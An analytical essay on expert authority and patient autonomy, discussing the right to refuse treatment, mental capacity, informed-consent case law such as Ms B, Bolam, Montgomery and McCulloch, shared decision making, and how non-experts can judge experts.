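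The surgeon might claim to know better than the patient whether he should have the operation, all things considered. To test this claim, the patient would have to judge how well she weighs months of convalescence against the risk of a burst artery, and he can do that only by relying on his own view of what those months are worth. Here Viehoff's argument applies to a single patient as well as to a country, because judging the expert is about as hard as judging the question. Viehoff also notes that in some matters, such as romance, acting on one's own judgement can be more important than getting the right answer. A man in his seventies could feel the same about how to spend the years he has left.

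Expertise can still create a duty to obey when someone already has a duty that only the expert knows how to carry out. In Viehoff's example, a man on a plane has a heart attack. A doctor can't perform the resuscitation himself, but he can tell another passenger how. She has a duty to try to save the man, and the best way to do so is to follow the doctor's orders, so she ought to do what the doctor says because he says it. The doctor doesn't have to know anything about ethics. But if she had no good reason to save the man, the doctor's orders wouldn't give her one.

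A surgeon's instructions to her patient are usually conditional in the same way. If he has decided to have the operation, he should stop eating before the anaesthetic when she tells him to, but he can have breakfast if he cancels. Her trainee has less freedom, because he has a duty to the patient and the team has to act together. If she tells him to clamp the artery now and he would rather wait a minute, he should normally clamp it.

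## The freedom to refuse and where it stops

A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon knows best. He doesn't have to understand arteries, win an argument or get her to agree. He only has to know that he doesn't want the operation. He needs to know more to use his other protections. He has to judge a surgeon's record before he can choose a good one, and he has to know when she is likely to be wrong before he can sensibly override her.

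The best argument for letting a patient refuse treatment without giving a reason is that if he needed a good reason, somebody would have to judge it. If Hardwig is right, only people with medical training can tell whether a medical objection is sound. The patient would then need one doctor's permission to refuse another doctor's treatment, which would not protect him if he suspected that doctors were covering for each other.

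A patient who refuses an incompetent surgeon is safe from her even if he never learns that she is incompetent. But he may also refuse a good surgeon and die of something she could have repaired. Anyone who defends the right to refuse has to accept that some people will use it badly. In return, a surgeon can't operate on a patient merely on the basis of a claim he can't check, and has to persuade him first.

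### Ms B's ventilator

The High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) concerns a social work manager in England. In February 2001, bleeding in her spinal cord paralysed her from the neck down. She could soon speak and move her head, but she couldn't breathe without a ventilator, and doctors put her chance of ever breathing without one at less than 1%. That spring she asked the hospital to switch off the ventilator.

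Two of the hospital's psychiatrists found Ms B mentally capable of making the decision, and staff agreed to give her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. Then one psychiatrist changed her report, the other changed his to match, and the hospital called off the preparations. In August an independent psychiatrist found Ms B capable. The hospital accepted this, but the doctors who had cared for her for months couldn't bring themselves to turn off the machine, and one felt she was being asked to kill Ms B.

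The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, held in March 2002 that the hospital trust had been treating Ms B unlawfully since August. The Independent's *Miss B* gives the damages as £100. A competent adult may refuse treatment for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all, even if she will die as a result. Doctors who are unwilling to carry out her wishes must find others who will, and another hospital had offered Ms B a bed.

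Ms B didn't legally need a reason to refuse treatment, but she gave many. In two written statements and about an hour and a half of oral evidence, she told the judge about her faith, her friends and the kind of death she feared, and the judge found her exceptionally impressive. A patient who didn't answer the psychiatrists' questions would have had the same right to refuse, but the psychiatrists might have doubted that she could weigh up her situation. In practice, people who can explain their decisions well probably find it easiest to use this right.

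### Who is capable of refusing

English law presumes that an adult can decide about his own treatment. Under the test the High Court applied, which predates the Mental Capacity Act 2005, he lacks capacity if some impairment or disturbance of his mind leaves him unable to do either of two things:

1. Understand and retain the information that matters to the decision, especially the likely consequences of having the treatment or not having it.
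2. Use that information and weigh it to reach a decision.

A man who refuses surgery because he keeps forgetting that he has an aneurysm fails this test, but he would pass if he remembered the aneurysm and preferred to risk going without surgery.

A spinal surgeon told the court that Ms B was mentally competent but couldn't make an informed decision until she had tried rehabilitation, which might take two years. He had studied patients who, soon after their injuries, had wanted to die and were later grateful that doctors had ignored their wishes, though none of the patients he studied had gone home still dependent on a ventilator. Their gratitude is a good reason to recommend rehabilitation, but as the judge pointed out, if patients had to experience it before they could decide, nobody could refuse it.

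In an earlier case that she quoted, Lord Donaldson said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." He might have meant that a patient needs more ability to make a dangerous choice, though a dangerous choice isn't always harder to understand. "If we switch this off, you will die" is easy to understand, while the side effects of two blood-pressure tablets may be confusing even though the choice between them matters much less.

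He might also have meant that doctors should be surer of a patient's capacity when more is at stake. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient lacks capacity. She counts overriding a capable patient as a harm of 10. She counts accepting an incapable patient's refusal as a harm of 1 if he refuses a cream for a rash, and 90 if he refuses surgery on a burst artery. To do the least expected harm, she should override his refusal of the cream only if the chance that he lacks capacity is above about 91%, but his refusal of the surgery if it is above 10%. So she should operate against his will, although he is probably capable of refusing.

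This shows why the stakes seem to matter, but also how much depends on the doctor's own values. The figure of 90 is the doctor's estimate of how bad dying would be for the patient. Ms B thought life on a ventilator was worse than death, so by her own values there was no reason for extra caution. A doctor who doubts a patient's capacity may also doubt how he weighs the outcomes, but then she can always find grounds for overriding him when she thinks his choice is terrible.

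If the doctor thinks that refusing surgery is far more dangerous than having it, then under this rule the man might be capable of saying yes but not of saying no on the same morning, even though both answers require him to understand the same facts. A finding that he lacks capacity would then reflect her opinion of his choice more than the state of his mind.

Tom Sensky, a psychiatrist who examined Ms B for the court, thought her doctors had mistakenly started from her decision, which they disagreed with, instead of her ability to make it. His criticism doesn't explain why the two psychiatrists changed their reports in April, which Ms B's lawyers didn't challenge. But Butler-Sloss warned doctors against confusing a patient's capacity with the nature of her decision, since an unusual choice may reflect unusual values.

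Doctors can reasonably examine a refusal more carefully when its consequences can't be reversed. The patient might need a longer conversation, or a second assessor from outside the hospital. But the standard for judging whether the patient is able to decide should stay the same, and doctors should be equally careful when a patient agrees to something dangerous, such as an experimental operation. The expert whose advice was rejected shouldn't make the final decision about whether the patient is capable of refusing.

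The assessment also has to be quick. While a patient's capacity is in doubt, doctors keep treating him according to their view of his best interests, so every delay gives them the result they wanted. Ms B spent seven more months on the ventilator after the hospital accepted that she could decide.

### Emergencies and children

If a man's aneurysm bursts and he collapses unconscious, he can't refuse treatment, and his doctors have a duty to do what they think is best for him. He can refuse in advance, but he has to foresee what will happen. Ms B had signed a living will in 1999, but her doctors told her it wasn't specific enough to cover the ventilator.

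Parents usually decide for a young child. If they object to a treatment, doctors should ask a court to decide unless there is no time. The Court of Appeal's *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005) describes a case in which doctors gave a child diamorphine because they thought the child was dying. The mother objected because she believed they meant to hasten the death. The dispute ended in a fight in the hospital. She then took the child away, and the child recovered. The European Court of Human Rights held that the doctors had violated the family's rights because they had time to go to court but didn't.

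The mother was right that time, but another parent might refuse a blood transfusion that would save a child's life. An adult has the right to refuse treatment because he bears the result himself. When a parent refuses treatment for a child, the child bears the result, so there is a better case for letting a judge intervene.

### Danger to other people

In 1902, smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the board of health ordered everyone who hadn't been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated. A man named Jacobson refused, saying that vaccination had made him ill for a long time as a child and that his son had reacted badly too. A court fined him five dollars.

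In *Jacobson v. Commonwealth of Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld Jacobson's fine for refusing vaccination because a community may defend itself against an epidemic. The court reasoned that the authorities could likewise quarantine a traveller who seemed healthy if there had been yellow fever on his ship. Jacobson wanted to prove that vaccination was dangerous and that some doctors thought it useless. The court answered that choosing between medical opinions was a job for the legislature. It left room for an exception if vaccination would seriously harm or kill a person because of his condition.

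The board's expertise was only part of the case against Jacobson. Its power came from a law the legislature had passed, and the danger to his neighbours justified that power. If smallpox weren't contagious, the board's members would have known just as much about vaccines, but they wouldn't have had that reason to fine him. Their power was also limited. According to Jacobson's own lawyers, no American state vaccinated people by force, so he faced a fine for refusing.

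This argument is weaker when a vaccine mainly protects the person who receives it. In 2021 the Los Angeles school district required its employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. According to UNLV's *Chapter 7.B.1*, a panel of appeal judges held in 2024 that *Jacobson* did not control a case in which the vaccine didn't prevent transmission. A larger panel of the same court reheard the case and rejected that distinction in 2025. Reason's *Upholding a Vaccine Mandate, the 9th Circuit Embraces an Alarmingly Broad Definition* (2025) reports critics' complaint that such a mandate is paternalism, not protection of the public. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Deny Review of Los Angeles Schools’ Vaccine Mandate* (2026). The district had already withdrawn the policy by then.

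The critics are right that protecting a person from himself needs a different justification from protecting his neighbours. A school district might reply that pupils suffer when many teachers are seriously ill. But a similar argument would apply to a teacher who refuses to have an aneurysm repaired, and few people would want his employer to insist on surgery.

Pregnancy is another test of the limit, because a woman's refusal may endanger the fetus. According to Katz and Holder, in *Informed Consent*, some American courts in the 1980s ordered women to have caesarean sections they had refused. In one case both the woman and her premature baby died after the operation. Courts have since turned down many hospitals' requests for such orders, and several states don't allow doctors to give a pregnant woman a transfusion against her will, even to save the fetus. So danger to another doesn't always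 defeat a refusal, and forced surgery is a much greater intrusion than a five-dollar fine.

### No right to demand another treatment

Leslie Burke wanted to make sure he would get treatment. He had a degenerative brain condition and would eventually lose the ability to swallow. He feared that doctors would then decide his life was no longer worth living and stop feeding him through a tube. The first judge in his case, Mr Justice Munby, ruled that Burke's wish to be fed determined what was in his best interests, at least until he was close to death.

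The Court of Appeal set this ruling aside. It held that a patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't entitle him to insist on a particular treatment. The doctor decides which treatments would benefit the patient overall and explains their risks, and the patient accepts one of them or none. If he wants a different treatment, the doctor should discuss it with him and offer to arrange a second opinion, but she doesn't have to provide the treatment. Even when a patient chooses between two operations, he is only refusing one of the two his doctor was willing to perform.

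The court thought that Burke had nothing to fear. Doctors who accept a patient have a duty to take reasonable steps to keep him alive, and a doctor who deliberately let him die by stopping his food while he was competent and wanted to live would have no defence to a charge of murder. The Judicial Communications Office's *Judgment Summary* (2005) points out that he hadn't lost. But his protection came from the doctors' duty, and his wish merely reinforced it. In the last stage of life, when tube feeding may do no good or even hasten death, a patient can't demand it if his doctor thinks it would harm him. Similarly, doctors must follow a valid advance refusal but need only take an advance request into account.

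Burke had wanted to know who would decide, and he was largely told that he could rely on his doctors to do their duty. Not everyone was satisfied with this, and *Taking account of the views of the patient* (2007) defends Munby and argues that some in the medical community misinterpreted his judgment.

Still, there are good reasons to treat refusals and demands differently. A patient who refuses an operation only asks the surgeon to leave him alone, while a patient who demands one asks her to perform an operation she believes will hurt him. The patient making the demand is also overriding her medical judgment, so he needs to be right about medicine as well as about what he wants.

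Refusing treatment and demanding it can be hard to tell apart when a patient depends on other people. The Court of Appeal (2023) considered the case of JJ, who wanted boiled sweets, biscuits and crisps. His healthcare provider had put him on a soft diet and wouldn't give him these foods, because he might choke to death and its staff might face prosecution. JJ could be seen as refusing a diet, but the court also asked whether a patient may demand treatment that his doctor doesn't think clinically indicated. In Burke's case, the answer was no. A man who buys his own food can refuse a soft diet without anyone's help, but JJ needed someone to give him the food he wanted. Ms B also needed somebody else to act, but switching off her ventilator legally counted as respecting a refusal.

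### Katz's complaint about consent

A patient can't refuse a risk he has never heard of. The old law of battery, which forbids touching people without their consent, doesn't help him much. It makes a surgeon liable for operating without permission, even if the operation succeeds, but it only requires her to tell him what she is going to do and get his agreement, not to explain the risks.

American judges began to speak of "informed consent" in 1957. They said patients had a right to thorough self-determination and that doctors had to volunteer the important risks and alternatives. Jay Katz, a doctor who taught at Yale Law School and wrote the main part of Katz and Holder's article, complained that this rhetoric "seemed to promise more than it delivered."

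His reason was that judges almost everywhere treated a failure to inform as negligence, not battery. Under negligence law, doctors in most states had to disclose only what a reasonable doctor would, and most doctors at the time believed in telling patients very little. A patient also had to show that he had suffered physical harm and that he would have refused if he had known the risk. Beginning in 1972, some courts set their own standard of disclosure, but even they kept these last two requirements, and they asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, not what the actual patient would have.

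Suppose a man nursed his father after a stroke and would refuse any operation that might cause one. His surgeon doesn't mention that an operation carries a small risk of stroke, and he agrees to it. If all goes well, he has no claim, though the surgeon has taken the decision away from him. If he has a stroke, he can sue, but he will lose if the jury thinks a prudent person would have gone ahead. If he had known about the risk, he could have refused for the same reason the court now disregards. Katz thought the right to choose might be "precisely the right to be an 'unreasonable' person", but these rules protect only reasonable people.

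Katz also suspected that doctors helped to create the incompetence they complained of. Ill people tend to become more childlike, and he thought that withholding information from them might make this worse. If so, a doctor who tells her patient nothing may later find him incapable of deciding.

He was describing American law as it stood decades ago. Courts have since required doctors to disclose more, including, in some American cases, the risks of refusing a treatment. The British decision in *Montgomery* also required more disclosure. But Angela Holder reports in a postscript that most American courts applied the doctrine only to the risks of a procedure and not to facts about the doctor. One court took this view of a surgeon who hadn't told a child's parents that he was an alcoholic and had no licence. The parents could have refused to let him operate, but they didn't know about either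 reason to do so.

### What a veto is worth

Suppose a patient scores his options out of 100, giving 70 to a graft passed up through the groin, 50 to open repair and 40 to no operation. His surgeon prefers open repair. If she offers him both operations, he will choose the graft. If she offers only open repair, he will accept it, because he prefers it to no operation. His right to refuse guarantees him an option he scores at least 40, but she decides which of the better options he can have.

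Now suppose his aneurysm starts to leak, so that having no operation scores only 5. He would accept an operation that scored 10. He has the same legal right to refuse, but it protects him much less. The surgeon didn't cause the leak, and she may be too decent to take advantage of it. In other cases, whoever wants the person to agree creates the bad alternative. A teacher with rent to pay can refuse a vaccine that her employer requires, but that freedom isn't worth much if she will lose her job.

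The hospital offered Ms B several options, including a programme that would reduce the number of breaths from the ventilator over about three weeks, without increasing them again if she couldn't cope. It didn't include painkillers and was almost certain to end in her death. The judge concluded that it seemed designed to help the staff rather than Ms B, because they couldn't face switching the machine off. Ms B turned it down, along with a place at a rehabilitation clinic and a bed in a hospice that wouldn't agree to withdraw the ventilator. Each refusal left her on the ventilator, because nobody had offered to switch it off.

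Lidz, who taught psychiatry and sociology in Pittsburgh, agreed with critics that society gives medical professionals so much authority that patients struggle to go against what those professionals want.

Refusing is harder still once work has begun. A homeowner can sack a builder who has taken off her roof, but she then has no roof until she finds another builder willing to finish the job. Ms B decided against rehabilitation partly because she thought that if she went and didn't change her mind, it would be extremely difficult to have the ventilator withdrawn. She said she would have tried it six months earlier. One psychiatrist believed she might still go if she was sure of having the final say, but she told Sensky she would consider it only if the court ruled against her. Experts who want people to try something should therefore make it easy for them to stop.

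A right to refuse lets a person avoid unwanted treatment, provided that others accept he is capable of refusing. But the expert still decides what to offer, so the right doesn't help someone whose doctors want to do too little. Jane Campbell, who is severely disabled by a muscle-wasting disease, caught pneumonia in 2003. The Court of Appeal recounts that two consultants were inclined to think she wouldn't want a machine if she needed one to breathe. They changed their minds only when her husband showed them a photograph of her receiving her degree.

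## From professional custom to principles for sharing power

Patients can use their right to refuse treatment only if someone tells them what they would be refusing and what the alternatives are. For decades, British judges mostly let doctors decide how much to tell them. The judges applied a practice-based rule, which is based on what members of a profession customarily do. A power-sharing principle instead divides decisions between experts and non-experts on general grounds, such as who bears the outcome, regardless of the profession's customs. Courts in several countries now use such principles to decide what doctors must disclose, though custom still governs part of the question in Britain.

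### What other doctors would say

In August 1954, a depressed salesman named John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. The seizure broke some of his bones. Nobody had warned him of this risk, and he sued the hospital. The Queen's Bench Division decided the case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, in 1957.

The expert witnesses disagreed about warnings. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*, one distinguished psychiatrist said he always told patients about the hazards. Several others thought it unnecessary to mention fractures, and one feared that the full details might drive a patient away. Bolam lost after the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. According to Brooke (2015) in *Patients, Doctors and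 the Law (1963-2003)*, the judge added that the jury might well excuse a doctor who saw the treatment as a sick man's only hope and didn't stress dangers he believed to be minimal.

This rule is sensible for questions such as whether to hold a patient down during a seizure, because groups of competent doctors may disagree and a judge with no medical training is poorly placed to say which group is right. But when judges apply it to warnings, any doctor may keep quiet about a risk as long as enough respectable colleagues would do the same. If the whole profession kept quiet, no patient could win a case. *The Rise of “The Bolam Test” (1995)* argues that courts had become too deferential and should firmly take back the power to decide what a doctor owes a patient.

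### What the patient would want to know

American judges were among the first to do so. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when a surgeon operated on his spine to find the cause of pain between his shoulder blades. Canterbury didn't ask about the risks, and his mother heard only that the operation was no more serious than any other. He ended up with permanent disabilities, which he blamed on the surgery. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit based a doctor's duty to disclose on what a reasonable patient would need to know. In a passage from PolyU's *Canterbury v Spence*, the court calls it the patient's prerogative to decide where his own interests lie, even if a doctor's training makes the answer seem obvious to the doctor.

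A reasonable patient might still ignore a risk that matters a great deal to one particular patient. Maree Whitaker was almost blind in one eye. A surgeon, Christopher Rogers, operated on that eye without telling her about a serious complication that affects the other eye in about one in 14,000 operations. It happened to her, and she became almost totally blind. Most people might ignore a risk that small, but she had only one good eye and had asked anxiously about risks before the operation.

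In the High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), she kept her damages of about 808,000 Australian dollars. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk in either of two situations:

1. A reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.
2. The doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it.

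The judges accepted that professional opinion often settles whether a surgeon operated properly. But they said that whether a patient had the information she needed to choose was "a question of a different order", because disclosing a risk doesn't normally take special medical skill. In a later case, the High Court of Australia accepted that a court might sometimes have only professional practice to base its decision on, but held that the decision still belongs to the court.

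### Mrs Montgomery's baby

British law changed more slowly. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, largely kept the Bolam rule for warnings. Lord Bridge made an exception for risks so serious that no prudent doctor would hide them, such as a 10% risk of a stroke. He also thought a doctor should truthfully answer a patient who asked about risks. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court criticised relying on patients to ask, because those who know least about their risks most need an explanation but are the least able to ask for one.

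Nadine Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were both family doctors. She was diabetic and just over five feet tall, and in 1999 she was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this risk. Mrs Montgomery said she was worried about the baby's size but didn't ask about specific risks. The Scottish courts held that a general worry didn't oblige the doctor to explain them.

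The baby's shoulders got stuck, and it took 12 minutes to free him. Lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy. A caesarean section would have prevented his injuries, and Dr McLellan would have performed one if his mother had asked.

Dr McLellan said she didn't discuss the risk because if she did, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests. Her reasoning had some basis. Staff can usually free the baby with simple manoeuvres, and the judges put the risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm at about 1 in 500 and the risk of anything worse much lower. Two of the health board's expert witnesses agreed with her, which was enough for her to win under the Bolam rule. But her reasoning was an argument against having a caesarean, and she could have put it to Mrs Montgomery, who might have been persuaded.

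The Supreme Court ruled for Mrs Montgomery and adopted the Australian test. Its best argument was that doctors who disagree about whether to mention a risk may simply differ in how much respect they think patients deserve, and medical training doesn't make anyone an authority on that. Disagreements about an operation itself, by contrast, may reflect different schools of medical thought.

Apart from emergencies, the judges allowed two exceptions. A patient can decline to hear about the risks, and a doctor can withhold information if she reasonably thinks that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. But she can't withhold it just to stop the patient from making a choice she disagrees with.

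### Who draws up the list of options

A patient who knows every risk of one operation still has little choice if nobody mentions the alternative. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that doctors must also tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments, but it did not say who decides which ones are reasonable.

Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist considered anti-inflammatory drugs inappropriate, because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. She didn't tell him about the drugs. He died the day after he left hospital for the second time, and his family argued that she should have told him about them.

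The family lost in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), where the UK Supreme Court held that the Bolam rule determines which alternatives are reasonable. The judges imagined a condition with ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible group of doctors would consider. If a doctor thinks that only four are reasonable, and a responsible group agrees with her, she must tell the patient about all four but needn't mention the other six, even if she knows that other responsible doctors would offer them.

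The court gave several reasons. It didn't want to make a doctor present a treatment she considers wrong for the patient, and a patient who hears about ten treatments may understand less than one who hears about four. A doctor also can't foresee what a judge will later consider reasonable after hearing rival experts, and a lawyer for the doctors' regulator said the judge would be looking back with hindsight. Doctors would probably protect themselves by listing every possible treatment.

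These are good reasons not to make doctors mention every treatment anyone has tried. They are weaker when a doctor knows many of her colleagues would offer something she wouldn't. She could say, "Some surgeons would offer you this, but I wouldn't, and here is why." That takes a minute and doesn't require her to recommend anything. The court thought even this duty would make the law harder to apply and put her in a conflict, but doctors often explain why they advise against something.

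The McCulloch family's lawyers also argued that when a doctor calls a treatment clinically suitable, she is making a value judgment that the patient may not share. The man with the aneurysm, for example, might weigh early risks against later ones differently from his surgeon. But if she decides that a graft through the groin isn't reasonable for him, and enough of her colleagues agree, she doesn't have to tell him about it.

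After these cases, patients no longer have to ask the right question to hear about a material risk, and a judge can find a doctor negligent for not disclosing one even if all her colleagues would have kept quiet. Doctors kept control over the medical facts and the list of options, so a doctor can still steer a patient by leaving out an option if enough respectable colleagues would also leave it out.

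### What kind of relationship should replace custom

Judges say more about what a doctor must disclose than about how she and her patient should reach a decision together. Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel, both doctors, distinguished four models of this relationship. In the paternalistic model, the surgeon chooses the operation she thinks best and tells the patient enough to get his agreement. In the informative model, she gives him the figures for each operation and he chooses. In the interpretive model, she helps him work out what he wants, perhaps by asking what he hopes to be doing next summer. In the deliberative model, she also discusses what he ought to want, and might tell him that he is wrong to risk ten years of life to avoid three months of convalescence.

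The informative model suits a patient who already knows what he wants, but a man who learned about his aneurysm last week may not. The interpretive model will probably help him more. The deliberative model is riskier, because a surgeon's training doesn't make her an authority on how to live. But a patient may find it useful to hear her honest objection to his plans, and he is free to reject it.

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, issued guidance in 2008 telling them to explain the options, including having no treatment. They could recommend one but not pressure the patient to accept it. The patient would then weigh the options, along with anything that mattered to him outside medicine, and decide.

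Watkins (2022), in *How do doctors make decisions about information disclosure?*, objects that reforms like these turn doctors into service providers and patients into consumers. He argues that doctors have long adapted what they say to each patient, guided by their duty to do what is best for him. After Montgomery, he thinks, they are so unsure what the law requires that many protect themselves by telling patients everything. If he is right, patients who used to hear too little may now hear too much to pick out what matters to them. The Supreme Court had warned that doctors don't fulfil their duty by flooding patients with technical information or getting a signature on a form, but a surgeon who fears a lawsuit may still feel safer relying on a long form than on a good conversation.

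### Shared decision making and its results

Shared decision making is the attempt to turn that conversation into a method. A commentary in the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Sharing Health Decisions* (2020) breaks it down into three elements:

1. The doctor and patient both recognize that there is a decision to make.
2. They both understand the risks and benefits of each option.
3. They take account of the doctor's guidance and the patient's preferences and values when they decide.

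The method works best when there is more than one medically reasonable option and the best one depends on the patient. It is less useful when a patient's aneurysm has just burst.

A decision that doctor and patient make carefully together can still leave the patient unhappy. The same commentary discusses Ms S, a 60-year-old with early breast cancer. She could have the whole breast removed or have a smaller operation followed by radiation, with the same chance of survival. She chose removal to avoid radiation, and later regretted it. The commentary notes that among men with prostate cancer, those who were less involved in the decision regretted it less. This may be partly because men who trust their doctors are less likely to second-guess them. But sharing a decision also means sharing the blame for it, and some people may be better off without that. Ms S's regret doesn't show that she and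 her surgeon decided badly, since she knew what she was choosing and had her own reason for it.

It is less clear how often this happens in real consultations. Brown and Salmon (2018), in *Reconciling the theory and reality of shared decision‐making*, conclude that shared decision-making has had very little influence on consultations after more than thirty years of theory and research. In cancer care, their example, patients are often too shocked to take part or lack the technical knowledge. Doctors commonly make the decision themselves and ask the patient to agree, and many patients want them to. The editor of the AMA issue adds that many patients find the process unsatisfying even when their doctors believe they are sharing decisions, so a doctor's report that she involves her patients isn't good evidence that she does.

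Brown and Salmon want doctors to lead only as much as each patient needs. A doctor should first ask how the patient reached their preference. For example, a woman might want her whole breast removed because she believes taking out more tissue makes her more likely to survive. If that is false in her case, the doctor should tell her so, or she may have a bigger operation for no benefit. If asking questions doesn't help, the doctor can recommend an option and, ultimately, decline to perform a procedure that the patient wants for unreasonable reasons.

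This is more realistic than assuming that every patient arrives with settled preferences and only needs information. The danger is that the doctor judges which reasons are unreasonable. She can check a belief about survival against the evidence, but Brown and Salmon also let doctors question a woman who says that only the most drastic action will reassure her. That woman may have ignored other ways to reduce her risk, or she may understand her own fear well. Brown and Salmon accept that doctors sometimes get patients' values wrong, so they want doctors to lead as little as possible.

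### Five principles for sharing power

A list of principles could apply to a lawyer or an engineer as well as a doctor. Here are five candidates:

1. Experts settle the facts, and clients settle the aims.
2. The people who bear the outcome of a decision should have the most say in it.
3. A step that can't be reversed requires more explanation and a second opinion.
4. Advice that nobody can check earns less authority.
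5. The client must be able to afford to leave.

Courts have come closest to the principle about facts and aims. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors should identify the risks of an operation, but that the patient should decide which risks to run. It also linked the patient's choice to the fact that he lives with the consequences, which is one reason to give most say to whoever bears the outcome. The general wording of that principle and the other three principles were written for this report to cover cases outside the courts' rules.

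The man with the aneurysm can use the division between facts and aims to choose between the two operations. His surgeon can tell him that, out of every 100 people, two fewer die in hospital after the graft than after open repair, but 18 more need further procedures within fifteen years. He then judges how bad each outcome would be. On these figures alone, he should prefer the graft if he thinks dying in hospital would be more than nine times as bad as needing another procedure, and most people would surely think it is. If the surgeon still recommends open repair, she must be relying on other facts, such as how many people die years later when a graft fails, and she should tell him what they are.

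He will also bear most of the consequences, since he is the one who may die or spend months recovering. That gives him the final say over whether to have an operation. His daughter may have to look after him, so he should listen to her too, but she has much less at stake. The surgeon's reputation may be affected, but that is a poor reason to give her a say in the decision.

Open repair can't be undone, so he should have time to ask a second surgeon. Waiting probably adds little risk. Fewer than 1 in 100 slightly smaller aneurysms burst in a year, so their risk over two weeks is less than about 1 in 2,600. Nobody knows the exact risk for an aneurysm of his size, but even if it were ten times as high, waiting two weeks would add a risk of about 1 in 260, compared with a 3 in 100 risk of dying in hospital after the operation.

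The patient can look up the death rates but not the surgeon's estimate of how well his heart would stand the strain, so she should tell him which parts of her advice come from published studies and which rest on her own judgment. He may still believe her estimate, but it shouldn't settle the matter by itself when a second surgeon could examine him and make an independent estimate.

Finally, the patient must be able to go elsewhere without losing too much. If asking for a second opinion sends him to the back of a six-month queue, he will probably accept whatever the first surgeon offers. A hospital that wants to give him a real choice should keep his place and send his scans to the other surgeon promptly. This puts some burden on the hospital, but much less than starting again would put on him.

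### Where the principles run into trouble

Facts and aims are harder to separate than the sum suggests. Calling an operation "reasonable" involves a value judgment, as the McCulloch family's lawyers argued. So does calling it a "success", since a surgeon may be satisfied if the artery holds, while the patient wants to be able to walk to the shops. The principle works best when the expert gives the client a separate figure for each thing that might matter, without adding them up. But she has to leave most facts out, and her choice depends partly on what she thinks is important.

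The principles can also conflict. If the aneurysm bursts, surgery is still irreversible, but the patient would probably die waiting for a second opinion. When both choices are irreversible, it makes more sense to compare what he would lose by waiting with what he might learn. A similar problem arises with advice that nobody can check. An experienced surgeon's best judgments may be the ones she finds hardest to explain, so a hospital that trusted only what she could document might waste much of what she knows.

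The principles also don't always show who should speak for the person affected. Mrs Montgomery's son bore by far the worst outcome of his birth, but he couldn't speak for himself, so his mother had to decide for them both. Dr McLellan could also have claimed to speak for their interests, but she was thinking mainly of the dangers of surgery to mothers, while a caesarean would have spared the baby. When the person who bears the outcome can't speak, the principle about outcomes doesn't settle who should represent him.

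Some patients don't want a share of the power. A man who is frightened, or who trusts his surgeon more than himself, may tell her to do whatever she thinks best. British law lets him decline to discuss the risks. Brown and Salmon argue that a patient can express his autonomy by trusting his doctor to lead. That seems right as long as he has really chosen this and can change his mind. Watkins points out that a surgeon who makes him go through every option because she fears a lawsuit isn't respecting that choice.

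The best argument for custom is that it is easy to establish. A surgeon can ask her colleagues what they tell patients, and a court can call a few of them as witnesses. To apply a principle, she has to guess what a judge will later think this patient would have cared about. The Supreme Court conceded in 2015 that lawsuits would become less predictable, but thought this was justified to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. In 2023 it left the list of options to the profession, partly because of the same worry about predictability.

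Professional custom is easy to follow partly because the people it governs write it. A doctor who tells patients too little is protected if enough of her colleagues do the same, and patients like Mrs Montgomery bear the harm. A profession can make a principle easier to apply by turning it into written guidance that a busy surgeon can look up. But the 1998 guidance in force when Mrs Montgomery was pregnant already included broadly what the Supreme Court later required of doctors. Dr McLellan didn't follow it, and nobody mentioned it in the Scottish courts. That is a reason to make the principle legally binding, at least for decisions as serious as an operation or a birth.

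Watkins would prefer to bring back the Bolam rule in a revised form, with a judge examining whether the doctor's decision made sense on its own terms and whether it met the standards society expects of the medical profession. This might leave a thoughtful doctor more room to adapt to a frightened patient. But a judge can't determine what society expects just by asking what other doctors do, so the revised rule would lose some of the predictability that made the old one attractive.

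## Whether non-experts can tell when an expert is wrong

If people can rarely tell when an expert is wrong, they will do best to defer to her almost completely, but if they often can, they should weigh her advice and sometimes go against it. Invented cases, such as the collector and the valuer, can't show how often people can tell, because whoever invents them decides how often each person is right. Answering that question takes evidence about real people, who may have to choose between two experts or may suspect that their only expert is mistaken.

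### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Suppose one surgeon wants to repair a man's aneurysm now and another wants to wait. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he could use to choose between them:

1. The arguments each surgeon gives for her own view and against the other's.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What people who are qualified to judge experts think of each, including the credentials they have awarded.
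4. Each surgeon's interests and biases.
5. Each surgeon's track record.

Levy agrees that these are the right things to look at, and that people do use them. But he thinks a non-expert who is really unsure whom to trust can't use them reliably, because applying each one takes expertise.

When two surgeons disagree, the patient usually can't judge whether either surgeon's premises are true or support her conclusion. Goldman thinks the patient can still learn something from how the argument goes. If the first surgeon answers every point the second makes, and the second never answers hers, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the patient can't tell whether her answers are good. Goldman admits that a well-coached speaker can create the same impression. Levy considers this a crippling problem in public disputes, where he expects well-prepared debaters to always outshine real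 experts who aren't also skilled at debating. Levy is probably right about televised debates on climate change. Two surgeons in a hospital are less likely to have rehearsed, so a failure to answer may be stronger evidence.

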